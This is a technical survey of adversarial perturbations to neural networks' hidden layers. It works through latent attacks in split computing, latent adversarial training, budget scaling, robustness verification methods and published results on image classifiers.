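# Adversarial perturbations inside neural networks, and how robustness to them is verified

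## What changes when a perturbation moves from the input to a hidden layer

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

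An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make an otherwise accurate network make a mistake. Most research changes the input, such as the pixels of an image, but changing the numbers passed between layers can also cause errors.

An attacker can sometimes alter a hidden layer's activations directly. In split computing, a phone may run the first few layers of a network and send the result wirelessly to a server, which runs the rest. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who alters the activations in transit. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) instead perturb the hidden layer themselves during training, hoping that the network will then handle unexpected inputs better. They state that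 they are not defending against an attacker with access to that layer. The algebra is the same in both settings, but a successful perturbation exposes a security vulnerability only in the split system. In latent adversarial training, it serves as a training example.

### Cutting the network in two

Pick a layer and cut the network there. The front part, g, maps the input x to a vector z = g(x), and the back part, h, maps z to the class scores, so the whole network computes h(g(x)). The vector z is the latent representation, and its entries are the activations. An input perturbation δ gives h(g(x + δ)). A latent perturbation d gives

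h(g(x) + d).

The front part processes δ before anything reaches h. It never sees d.

A network with one input number and two activations is enough to show what follows from this. Let the front part be

g(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(2 − x)),

and let the back part give the correct class the score z1 + z2 and the only other class the constant score 1. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, is then z1 + z2 − 1, and the decision is correct while the margin is positive. At x = 1 the latent representation is (1, 1) and the margin is 1.

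An attacker who can change only x cannot flip the decision, however large the change. As x increases from 0 to 2, z2 falls by as much as z1 rises, so their sum stays at 2 and the margin at 1. Outside that range, one activation is zero and the other is larger than 2, so the margin is above 1. But an attacker who can change z directly can reduce the margin from 1 to 0 by subtracting 0.5 from each activation. Subtracting more makes the margin negative and flips the decision.

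The "0.5" is a budget, the largest perturbation size allowed. A budget, usually written ε, needs a norm, which measures the size of a vector. The maximum norm (l∞) takes the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, the Euclidean norm (l2) takes the ordinary length, and the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The margin here is linear in d, and a linear function with weights a can fall by at most ε times the dual norm of a. The l∞ and l1 norms are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual. With a = (1, 1), the margin can therefore fall by at most 2ε under an l∞ budget, about 1.41ε under an l2 budget and ε under an l1 budget. The critical budgets for this network are 0.5, about 0.71 and 1, respectively.

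For images, these norms began as a rough stand-in for what a person would fail to notice, but people don't look at latent representations. Zhang and colleagues keep the norms anyway, arguing that they describe a worst case and have served in other fields without a human viewer, such as cybersecurity and wireless communication. That seems a fair defence of the norms, but it doesn't help in choosing ε. In a latent space, ε can be based on a physical limit, such as the power of a transmitter or the noise on a channel. Where no such limit exists, the experimenter simply picks it.

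### Searching for the worst perturbation

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main tool for this kind of search. It uses the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In its l∞ form, moved to the hidden layer, one step reads

d ← clip(d + η · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to d), −ε, ε).

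The attacker starts from d = 0 or a random point inside the budget and finds the direction in which changing each coordinate raises the loss. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step η in that direction and clips any that have left the budget. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops growing, and can restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss. The search takes somewhat less computation at a hidden layer than at the input, because g(x) is computed only once and the gradient runs through the back part alone.

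Both activations in the small network help the correct class, so the loss grows when either shrinks. With ε = 0.6 and η = 0.25, the first step gives d = (−0.25, −0.25) and a margin of 0.5, and the second gives d = (−0.5, −0.5) and a margin of 0. The third step would give d = (−0.75, −0.75), but clipping limits it to (−0.6, −0.6). The margin is then −0.2, so the attack succeeds at z = (0.4, 0.4).

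The same attack on x finds no harmful input. At x = 1 the gradient through z1 is +1 and the gradient through z2 is −1, so they cancel and the search has no direction to follow. In this case no harmful input exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that in general. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence that the attack usually gets close to the highest loss. They also conceded that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. Their experiments were on input perturbations, and the clustering need not occur at every hidden layer.

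Adversarial training includes this search in ordinary training. At each step, the trainer looks for a perturbation that maximises the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Casper and colleagues write this objective for both input and latent perturbations. The two versions differ only in whether the perturbation is added to the input of the network's front part or to that part's output.

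### Latent points that no input produces

The latent attack could succeed where the input attack could not because it left the reachable set, meaning all latent representations that some allowed input produces. In the small network, this set consists of the segment from (0, 2) to (2, 0) and two rays that run outward along the axes from its ends. Every point in the set satisfies z1 + z2 ≥ 2, but the successful attack landed on (0.4, 0.4), where z1 + z2 is only 0.8.

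Ren, Luo and Li (2026) state in *APEX* that any input change δ causes a latent change g(x + δ) − g(x), so an input perturbation is a latent perturbation restricted to those the front part can produce. For small δ, the latent change is roughly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of g at x. In the small network, J at x = 1 is the column (1, −1). Changing the input can move the latent point only along that direction, while the margin falls fastest along (−1, −1), at a right angle to it.

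Every failure at the input corresponds to a failure at the hidden layer, but many failures at the hidden layer correspond to no input. A proof of robustness to hidden-layer perturbations therefore also covers input perturbations, as long as every allowed input maps to a point inside the hidden-layer region that the proof covers.

If z has more entries than x, almost all of the latent space is out of reach of a ReLU front part. Its outputs lie on a finite number of flat pieces, each with at most as many dimensions as x, and these pieces have no volume in the latent space. Training seems to restrict the activations further. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (Nar and Sastry, 2019) argues that the signals in intermediate layers become low-dimensional as a classifier trains, and proves this for linear networks. The result concerns the training data, though, and an adversarial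 input can push the activations into directions that ordinary data hardly use.

A function is surjective if every point of its output space comes from some input. Casper and colleagues say that the maps between layers are typically not surjective, which lets latent training reach failures that a search over inputs would miss. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) examines common building blocks with equally many inputs and outputs. Two-layer ReLU blocks and standard softmax attention blocks (attention is the operation with which a language model mixes information between words) are not "almost always" surjective, meaning surjective for all weights outside a set of zero volume. But the arrangement that most current language models use is an exception, because it is surjective. It normalises the input x to a fixed scale, applies the block f, and adds the result back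 to x, giving f(LN(x)) + x.

The reason is easy to see. Normalisation keeps LN(x) within a bounded region, so f can only add a bounded amount M. To hit a target y one needs an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves some point where it is. That point is the required x. (Practical implementations add a small constant to the normalisation, which keeps the map continuous.)

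If the input to a stack of such blocks can be any vector of real numbers, it is too strong to call a hidden state "unreachable". This does not carry over to text, because a prompt selects its vectors from a finite vocabulary. Surjectivity also means only that some input produces the hidden state. That input may be far from x, so surjectivity does not show what an input within a small budget can do.

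Casper and colleagues clip perturbed activations to the smallest and largest values in the current batch of data, to lower the risk of moving into an irrelevant part of the latent space. This helps only partly, because clipping restricts each activation separately and doesn't enforce the relation between them. In the small network, if the inputs of a batch cover 0 to 2, both activations also range over 0 to 2, so clipping allows (0.4, 0.4) and even (0, 0), which no input can produce.

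Hidden-layer points that no input can reach can still be informative. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, deleted all pictures of one class, and gave its label to a random half of the pictures of another. The two classes then looked identical, and the trained network could separate them only by accident. As random noise on the activations grew, predictions moved steadily from one of these classes to the other, while noise on the pixels or weights caused no consistent shift. The noise was random rather than adversarial, but the result shows that perturbing the hidden layer gives access to structure that pixel noise misses. Ren and colleagues also prove that once the noise is large enough, the prediction stops depending on the input. From a failure under a huge latent budget, we therefore learn something about the layers after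 the perturbation but almost nothing about the input from which the test started.

### Why a latent budget has no natural size

Pixel values have a fixed range that a program can rescale to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.03 means 3% of the range for every network that reads the image. Activations have no such range. As Zhang and colleagues point out, their values depend on the model, and only the computer's number format limits them.

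A more fundamental difficulty than the missing limits is that many sets of weights compute the same function. For any positive factor s, ReLU(s·t) = s·ReLU(t). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by s, and dividing its outgoing weights by s, therefore leaves the network's function exactly the same. Each unit can have its own s. This is well known, and *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020) derives it as a special case of a more general symmetry and traces it through papers from 2015 onward. The rescaling doesn't affect input budgets, because x is unchanged, but it does change what a latent budget allows, because the unit's activation is multiplied by s.

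Multiplying the small network's first layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function it computes unchanged. The activations become ReLU(10x) and ReLU(20 − 10x), and the margin becomes 0.1·z1 + 0.1·z2 − 1. At x = 1 the latent representation is now (10, 10), and each coordinate has to move by 5 before the decision flips, so an experimenter would report robustness "up to 5" instead of "up to 0.5".

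| How the network is written | z at x = 1 | Margin | Critical l∞ budget | As a share of the largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | z1 + z2 − 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both activations × 10 | (10, 10) | 0.1·z1 + 0.1·z2 − 1 | 5 | 50% |
| Only z1 × 10 | (10, 1) | 0.1·z1 + z2 − 1 | about 0.91 | about 9% |

A relative budget works when all activations grow together, but it fails when only one does, as the last row shows. With only z1 scaled up, the margin falls by 1.1ε, so the critical budget is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The largest activation is 10, so the relative budget has dropped from 50% to about 9%, although the function has not changed.

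Rescaling a unit doesn't change the result if each activation has its own limit, proportional to its standard deviation over the data. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on removing unneeded units from networks, notes that scaling a unit by s multiplies the variance of its activation by s². The standard deviation is then multiplied by s, as the activation is, so the factor cancels. In the last row of the table, this means allowing z1 to move ten times as far as z2, and the critical value returns to 0.5. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance because each neuron may have its own distribution of activations, but found no clear difference in their results. Perhaps the neurons in the layers they perturbed already had similar spreads. They also trained at many different budgets, which would hide much of the effect.

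The scaling problem matters most when comparing attacks on the input with attacks on a hidden layer. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ran PGD with the same ε on the pixels and on the second layer's output. At ε = 0.05, accuracy fell to 78.64% under the input attack and 88.63% under the latent one; at ε = 0.10, it fell to 1.22% and 20.58%. They take this as support for their theorem that a latent attack does less harm than an input attack at the same level of information distortion. But equal ε does not mean equal distortion, because the second layer's output can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. If that output is made ten times larger and the attack's steps are scaled to match, a latent ε of 0.10 has the effect that 0.01 had before, leaving accuracy at 98.89%. If the output is instead made ten times smaller,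 a latent ε of 0.01 lowers accuracy to 20.58%, while the same ε at the pixels leaves it at 98.68%, so the ranking of the two sites reverses. Latent results are therefore informative within one fixed network, but comparing them across sites or networks requires a common scale, which is why some studies of split systems set the budget relative to the features that the receiver gets.

### Proving that no perturbation works

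An attack that finds no adversarial perturbation does not prove that none exists. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for every perturbation in the budget. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property holds.

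The annual competition for these tools enforces soundness with penalties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce an input on which the network failed.

With a perturbation between the two parts of a network, there are three different things one might want to prove.

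For one fixed input x, a verifier can check whether the decision holds for every latent perturbation within the budget. The front part of the network runs once to compute g(x), and the verifier then treats the back part as a complete network whose inputs lie in a small region around g(x). Existing tools can do this without modification.

A verifier can check whether the decision holds for every combination of an input x in some region and a latent perturbation d within its budget. The neatest way is to treat h(g(x) + d) as one larger network whose input is the pair (x, d). The framework in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) suits this because it bounds the output of a general computation graph when several input nodes vary at once.

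A property can be required to hold for **every input of a domain**, such as all images, and not just for those near a test image. A classifier can't keep its decision unchanged under small perturbations at every input, because any continuous network that uses more than one class has inputs on the border between classes, where an arbitrarily small change flips the decision. The useful version of the property therefore limits how far the output can move.

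The methods that follow differ in how much they track the relations between neurons. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does not track them at all. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the limits of the previous layer. For the lower limit, it uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight; for the upper limit, it does the reverse. In the small network, suppose x varies by 0.6 around 1 and each activation varies by a further 0.3. Then x and both activations lie between 0.4 and 1.6 before the latent perturbation, and each activation lies between 0.1 and 1.9 after it. The lowest sum these intervals allow is 0.2, so the IBP bound on the margin is −0.8. This bound is sound but too loose to be useful, because it pairs the smallest z1, which needs x = 0.4, with the smallest z2, which needs x = 1.6.

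Linear relaxation keeps track of such links. It bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the perturbed quantities and puts in the limits on x and d only at the end. Both units are active throughout this region, so ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(2 − x) is 2 − x. The margin becomes x + d1 + 2 − x + d2 − 1, which simplifies to 1 + d1 + d2 because the x terms cancel. The minimum of this expression is 0.4, which is the true minimum of the margin. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that linear bound propagation makes no approximation error on compositions of linear functions.

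| What may vary around x = 1 | IBP bound on the margin | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, by 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Input, by 0.6 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Input by 0.6 and latent by 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

IBP is exact in the first row because the coordinates of d are independent of one another. It stops being exact once the activations share a cause. The same error would appear if one first computed a box around all reachable activations and then verified the back part on that box. Even a complete verifier would then report (0.1, 0.1) as a failure. That result is correct for the box, but no allowed pair of x and d brings the sum of the activations below 1.4. The error arises because the box includes unreachable activations, so more computation on the back part cannot remove it.

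Linear relaxation has to approximate a ReLU that is unstable, meaning that its incoming value may have either sign. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong et al., 2026) describes the usual construction. If the incoming value t lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower bound is any line αt with α between 0 and 1. The choice of α can decide whether verification succeeds. If x varies by 1.5 in either direction, from −0.5 to 2.5, with no latent perturbation, both units become unstable. The lower bound on the margin is then −1 with α = 0 for both units, and 1, which is exact, with α = 1 for both. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient descent.

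Complete verifiers remove the approximation by considering cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give every unstable ReLU a variable a that must be either 0 or 1 and write y = ReLU(t) as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these constraints force y = t, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. A latent perturbation enters as ordinary variables between −ε and ε, so it adds no cases. Each unstable unit adds a binary variable, which in the worst case doubles the number of combinations to check. Tjeng and colleagues could still handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, because most units kept one sign over the small region around an image and needed no such variable. For one MNIST classifier and an l∞ budget of 0.1, they settled every test image, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% and proving that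 the others had none. When they computed the limits on each unit over all valid images instead of the small region, the average time per image rose from 3.52 to 57.96 seconds, even excluding a long one-off computation. This gives some idea of why questions about a whole domain are much harder.

Branch and bound is the general form of this case-splitting. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes complete verifiers as procedures that recursively divide the problem into more tractable pieces. In the small network, even IBP succeeds once the input range is split. With the latent budget of 0.3, its bound over any input interval of width w within [0, 2] is 0.4 − w. The full range of width 1.2 gives −0.8, each half gives −0.2 and each quarter gives 0.1, so four pieces complete the proof. Verifiers can split the input, as here, or split on whether a given ReLU is on or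 off. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

A common tool for verifying robustness at every input of a domain is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The back part of the small network has the constant 2 in the l∞ norm, so a latent perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by at most 2ε for any x. Since the undisturbed margin is at least 1 for every real x, the decision is safe everywhere for any latent budget below 0.5. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Le and colleagues use such a product, which is quick to compute but can be very loose. For the small network the product is 1 × 2 = 2, which would let an input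 change of 0.6 lower the margin from 1 to −0.2, although the margin is constant between 0 and 2.

How loose a bound is depends partly on the network, and training can tighten it. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) can be quite weak on networks in general. Including the IBP bound in the training loss changed the networks so that the bound became tight, and they reached better verified accuracy than networks trained with more sophisticated methods of the time.

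## Image classifiers trained against hidden-layer perturbations

Researchers have added adversarial perturbations to the hidden layers of image classifiers since the first papers on adversarial examples. They add these perturbations only during training. In these experiments, an attacker can change the image but not the hidden layers, so the method is judged by whether it improves accuracy on clean images or on images that an attacker has altered.

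### Growing activations and the last hidden layer

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared perturbing the input with perturbing the hidden layers. Adversarial training was then used largely as a regulariser, a way to keep a network from fitting noise in its training data. Szegedy and colleagues had reported that hidden-layer perturbations regularised best, but they had used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1.

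Goodfellow and colleagues built their perturbations with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. When activations had no upper limit, training made them very large, so it was usually better to perturb only the input. The rescaling described in the previous section explains this. If activations grow and the next layer's weights shrink to match, a hidden-layer perturbation of fixed size does less damage, but the network still gives the same output for every image. On a model whose units saturate, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input, which fits this explanation.

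Larger activations offer no protection against rotations, because turning an activation vector by a fixed angle moves a vector of length 10 ten times as far as a vector of length 1. Goodfellow and colleagues successfully trained networks with rotated hidden activations, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of additive perturbations at the input. The hidden layer may not be the cause, because small rotations of the input also regularised less well. The researchers suspected that such perturbations were too easy to resist.

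Perturbing the last hidden layer caused underfitting, where the network no longer fit its training data well. Only a linear map and the final conversion into probabilities follow that layer. A network with enough hidden units can keep its output constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points, but a linear map cannot. For two classes and a score w·z + b, an l∞ perturbation of size ε can always lower the correct class's lead by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Shrinking w reduces this effect but also weakens the response to clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues got their best hidden-layer results without perturbing the last hidden layer, although they give no accuracies for these comparisons.

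### Perturbations left over from the previous batch

*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues, 2018) perturbed hidden layers in much deeper networks, also to improve accuracy on clean images. Its method produces the perturbations with almost no extra computation.

FGSM normally needs an extra forward and backward pass for each batch of images, but ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at every layer. The layerwise method stores the signs of these gradients, multiplies them by ε, and adds them to the activations of the next batch. The backward pass on that batch supplies both the weight update and the signs for the batch after it.

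Each image therefore receives a perturbation computed for another image, usually one of a different class. To test whether this does any harm, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried it on a small network without adversarial training. At ε = 0.1, perturbing all layers with the previous image's gradients cut accuracy from 92.4% to 21.72%, while FGSM at the input cut it to 41.58%. These results aren't directly comparable, since the first method perturbs many layers and FGSM only one. In a more informative control experiment, applying the previous image's gradient to the input alone caused a negligible drop. Harmful directions seem to carry over from one image to another much better in hidden layers than in pixels.

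The method scales ε at each layer by the range of the gradients there. If activations grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to match, the gradients at that layer become ten times smaller, so ε shrinks when it would need to grow to offset the larger activations. Batch normalisation may have limited this problem, because it brings each feature to a standard spread over the current batch right before the perturbations are added. It doesn't fully prevent the problem, because it also applies a learned scale that training can increase.

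Training against hidden-layer perturbations improved accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network rose from 91.53% to 94.1%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the accuracy of the older AlexNet design rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. The gain on CIFAR-10 increased as the perturbations extended into deeper layers.

On clean images, the layerwise network was the most accurate at 91.2%, compared with 88.7% for a network trained on FGSM images and 89.4% for an ordinary one. Under FGSM at the input with ε = 0.1, it kept 68.37% accuracy, below the FGSM-trained network's 77.1% but well above the ordinary network's 34.7%. The 68.37% is weak evidence of robustness because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested robustness only with FGSM, and a network can resist that single-step attack while failing against PGD.

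### Budgets taken from real attacks

Robustness was the main goal of Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They took networks already trained against PGD perturbations of the input and examined how well each network's later layers alone resisted perturbations.

They set the budget for layer i from the displacement that input attacks cause there:

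ε_i ∝ mean of ‖g_i(x_adv) − g_i(x)‖∞,

where g_i is the front part up to layer i and x_adv is the attacked image. The formula leaves the constant of proportionality open. During training, they recompute the budget for each batch. If the whole layer's activations grow, the budget grows with them, which removes the loophole that Goodfellow and colleagues found.

With these budgets, PGD did more damage to the back parts than to the whole network on every dataset. Robustness generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

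Part of the gap arises because the budget is set using the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change in any activation. The latent attack may then change every activation by that amount, in any combination of directions. In the small network from the previous section, moving x from 1 to 1.3 changes the activations by (0.3, −0.3) and leaves the margin at 1. The resulting budget of 0.3 also allows a change of (−0.3, −0.3), which lowers the margin to 0.4 but cannot be produced by any input.

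Kumari and colleagues designed an attack whose results support this reading. It finds a harmful latent perturbation, searches for an image change that brings the activations close to the perturbed ones, and repeats both steps. It left adversarially trained networks with 47.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 22.87% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, compared with 47.41% and 23.01% under ten-step PGD. The new attack was clearly stronger only on MNIST, where it left accuracy at 90.78%, compared with 92.52% under 100-step PGD. If image changes could produce most of the harmful latent perturbations, an attack that targets them should have done better.

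Kumari and colleagues also used random noise to estimate local Lipschitz values, the largest ratio of output change to input change near a test point, and averaged the results over the test set. Adversarial training lowered the value for the whole network, but the back parts showed no such pattern. These estimates are weaker evidence than the attacks, because random noise can easily miss the steepest direction and because the value for a back part depends on the scale of its activations, which may differ between two separately trained networks.

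Their remedy, latent adversarial training (LAT), fine-tunes the finished network. For each batch, it runs PGD on the images and computes the loss on the result. It also runs PGD on the clean images' activations at one chosen layer and computes a second loss. The weights then move to reduce

ω · (input loss) + (1 − ω) · (latent loss).

On CIFAR-10, the best setting was ω = 0.2, which gives the latent loss four times the weight of the input loss. Fine-tuning took one to five passes through the data. For comparison, Kumari and colleagues also fine-tuned networks with more input PGD training and with Gaussian noise at the hidden layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent under 100-step PGD at the input, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 elsewhere.

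| Dataset | More input training | Gaussian latent noise | LAT | Clean accuracy, input training → LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19 | 46.41 | 53.04 | 87.27 → 87.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21 | 21.86 | 26.41 | 60.38 → 60.94 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.52 | 53.96 | 59.97 | 91.88 → 91.65 |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 groups of classes) | 16.04 | 17.32 | 20.11 | 91.83 → 89.86 |
| MNIST | 92.92 | 92.16 | 93.31 | 98.40 → 98.38 |

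Gaussian noise made little difference, so the gain depends on searching for a harmful perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that random noise does little because, if its mean is zero, it has on average no effect along any fixed direction. A one-step search at the hidden layer reached only 48.83% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the best layer for each dataset, which may overstate LAT's benefit. But choosing at random among four layers at each training step still gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10, so the choice of layer explains little of the gain there.

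### An independent test

Kumari and colleagues also ran black-box attacks, which do not use the network's gradients, and LAT again did better than input training alone. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) applied a stricter test, a set of four attacks called AutoAttack, to more than 50 published models. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when all class scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

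AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Kumari and colleagues from the reported 53.04% to 49.12%, and that of the model from Mądry and colleagues, which was trained only on input perturbations, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The first model's lead shrank from 6 points to about 5. That is a respectable result, given that AutoAttack cut the reported accuracy by more than 10 points in 13 of 49 tests of deterministic models.

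Some defences appear strong only because they make gradients useless to an attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. The LAT model shows little sign of this, since its accuracy was 58.20% under Square Attack alone, which uses no gradients, and 51.80% or lower under each gradient-based attack. AutoAttack is not adaptive, since it runs the same way against every model. But LAT adds no component to the network at test time, so an adaptive attacker has no special mechanism to work around.

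It is less clear that perturbing the hidden layer caused the improvement. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks overfit badly and that stopping training early matched the gains from virtually all recent improvements to the method. In Croce and Hein's tests, a model from Rice and colleagues kept 53.42% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, about 4 points more than the LAT model. The two models may differ in size and other details, so this is not a controlled comparison. But LAT starts from a finished network, so part of its benefit may come from undoing overfitting that stopping earlier would have prevented. The control with more input training can't rule this out, because more of the same training would not be expected to cure overfitting. A fair test would apply LAT to a network whose training had stopped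 before it overfit.

### Preventing the collapse of one-step training

PGD training is slow because each weight update needs several forward and backward passes through the network to find the perturbation. FGSM training needs only one, but it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses almost all its robustness to stronger attacks within a single epoch.

FGSM computes the gradient at the original image and takes one straight step to the edge of the allowed region. This works well if the loss is nearly linear within that region. But training can make the loss nonlinear, so that it is low at the point FGSM picks and high elsewhere. FGSM then no longer finds harmful perturbations, and the network stops learning to resist them.

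Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, tried to prevent this by perturbing hidden layers together with the input. One backward pass gives the gradient at the input and at every hidden layer. Their method, SLAT, sets

d_k = η_k · sign(G_k),

where G_k is the gradient of the loss at layer k, η_k is the step size there, and layer 0 is the input. It adds these perturbations at the input and two early hidden layers during the next forward pass, then updates the weights on the resulting loss.

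The regulariser follows from a first-order approximation. For small perturbations, each d_k changes the loss by about G_k · d_k, and the changes add up. A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so the perturbed loss is approximately

clean loss + Σ_k η_k ‖G_k‖₁.

Training on this loss therefore also pushes the gradients at the perturbed layers towards zero. Park and Lee connect small gradients with linearity through the second-order term dᵀHd, where the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. They approximate H by G_k G_kᵀ, which turns the term into (G_k · d)², and this is at most ‖d‖₂² ‖G_k‖₁². Under this approximation, smaller gradients make the loss closer to linear and FGSM more reliable.

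The derivation does not explain why hidden layers are needed. If only the input is perturbed, the same formula describes ordinary FGSM training, which also gets a gradient penalty and collapses anyway. The approximation also assumes a nearly linear loss, which is what breaks down in the collapse. The case for SLAT therefore rests on experiments, here on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Clean (%) | PGD, 50 steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Minutes |
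|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86 | 51.63 | 48.65 | 383.2 |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 82.88 | 48.90 | 46.22 | 297.9 |
| FGSM | 87.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 100.5 |
| SLAT | 85.91 | 47.06 | 44.62 | 104.6 |

Gradient alignment is a penalty that keeps the gradients at nearby images similar. SLAT without its hidden-layer perturbations is plain FGSM training, so comparing the last two rows shows the effect of those perturbations. They prevented the collapse and added about four minutes to training, but the resulting classifier was less robust than one trained with PGD.

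Park and Lee used η_k = 8/255 at every layer, for activations as well as pixels. Larger activations could in principle have weakened this penalty too, but the accuracy under input attacks shows that training did more than rescale them.

### Which layer to perturb

SLAT's robustness depended on which layers were perturbed. When Park and Lee perturbed two later groups of layers along with the input, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00%. Perturbing both the early and the late groups raised it to 43.58%, but clean accuracy dropped to 81.41%. They conjecture that training should restore linearity mainly at the early layers, since the part of the network after an early layer includes all the later layers.

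Kumari and colleagues, by contrast, got their best CIFAR-10 result at a fairly deep layer. The difference probably arises because LAT also runs multi-step PGD at the input, which already trains the early layers well. When SLAT perturbs only late layers, the early layers are trained against just a one-step input attack, a set-up that tends to collapse.

Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, choose which layers to regularise by measuring how far an attack on the input shifts each layer's activations. They divide this shift by the size of the layer's clean activations and flag layers where the ratio is unusually high. Their training loss penalises the ratio at the flagged layers, so it includes no latent perturbation. They report improvements of 8.52% and 7.55% for two CIFAR-10 networks,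 but these figures are sums over five test settings, and the average gains are about 1.7 and 1.5 points. The tests are too weak to establish a gain in robustness because they used FGSM, and even an undefended network kept 43.91% accuracy against that attack at ε = 0.03.

More recent evidence also favours early layers. *DeepDefense* (2025) describes a regulariser that aligns gradients with features layer by layer. In tests on CIFAR-10 with several attacks, including Square Attack and an automatic version of PGD, it helped most at the first layer and less at deeper ones. This method also works through a penalty, so the results are evidence about where to regularise but not a direct test of latent perturbations.

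### Newer methods and the remaining cost

Newer one-step methods can avoid the collapse by changing only the input perturbation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training, with or without a random start, collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 10/255. The paper's method, which builds the input perturbation with a different norm, kept 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Park and Lee reported 44.62% with the same network design, but in a separate experiment, so the 2-point difference doesn't establish which method is better. The newer model scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD, almost 9 points more than under AutoAttack, while SLAT's scores under the two attacks differed by less than 3 points.

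On CIFAR-100, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 22.93% accuracy under AutoAttack for a one-step method and 23.78% for ten-step PGD training. SLAT was about 3 points behind seven-step PGD training on that dataset. Hidden-layer perturbation is now one of several low-compute training methods, and not obviously the best.

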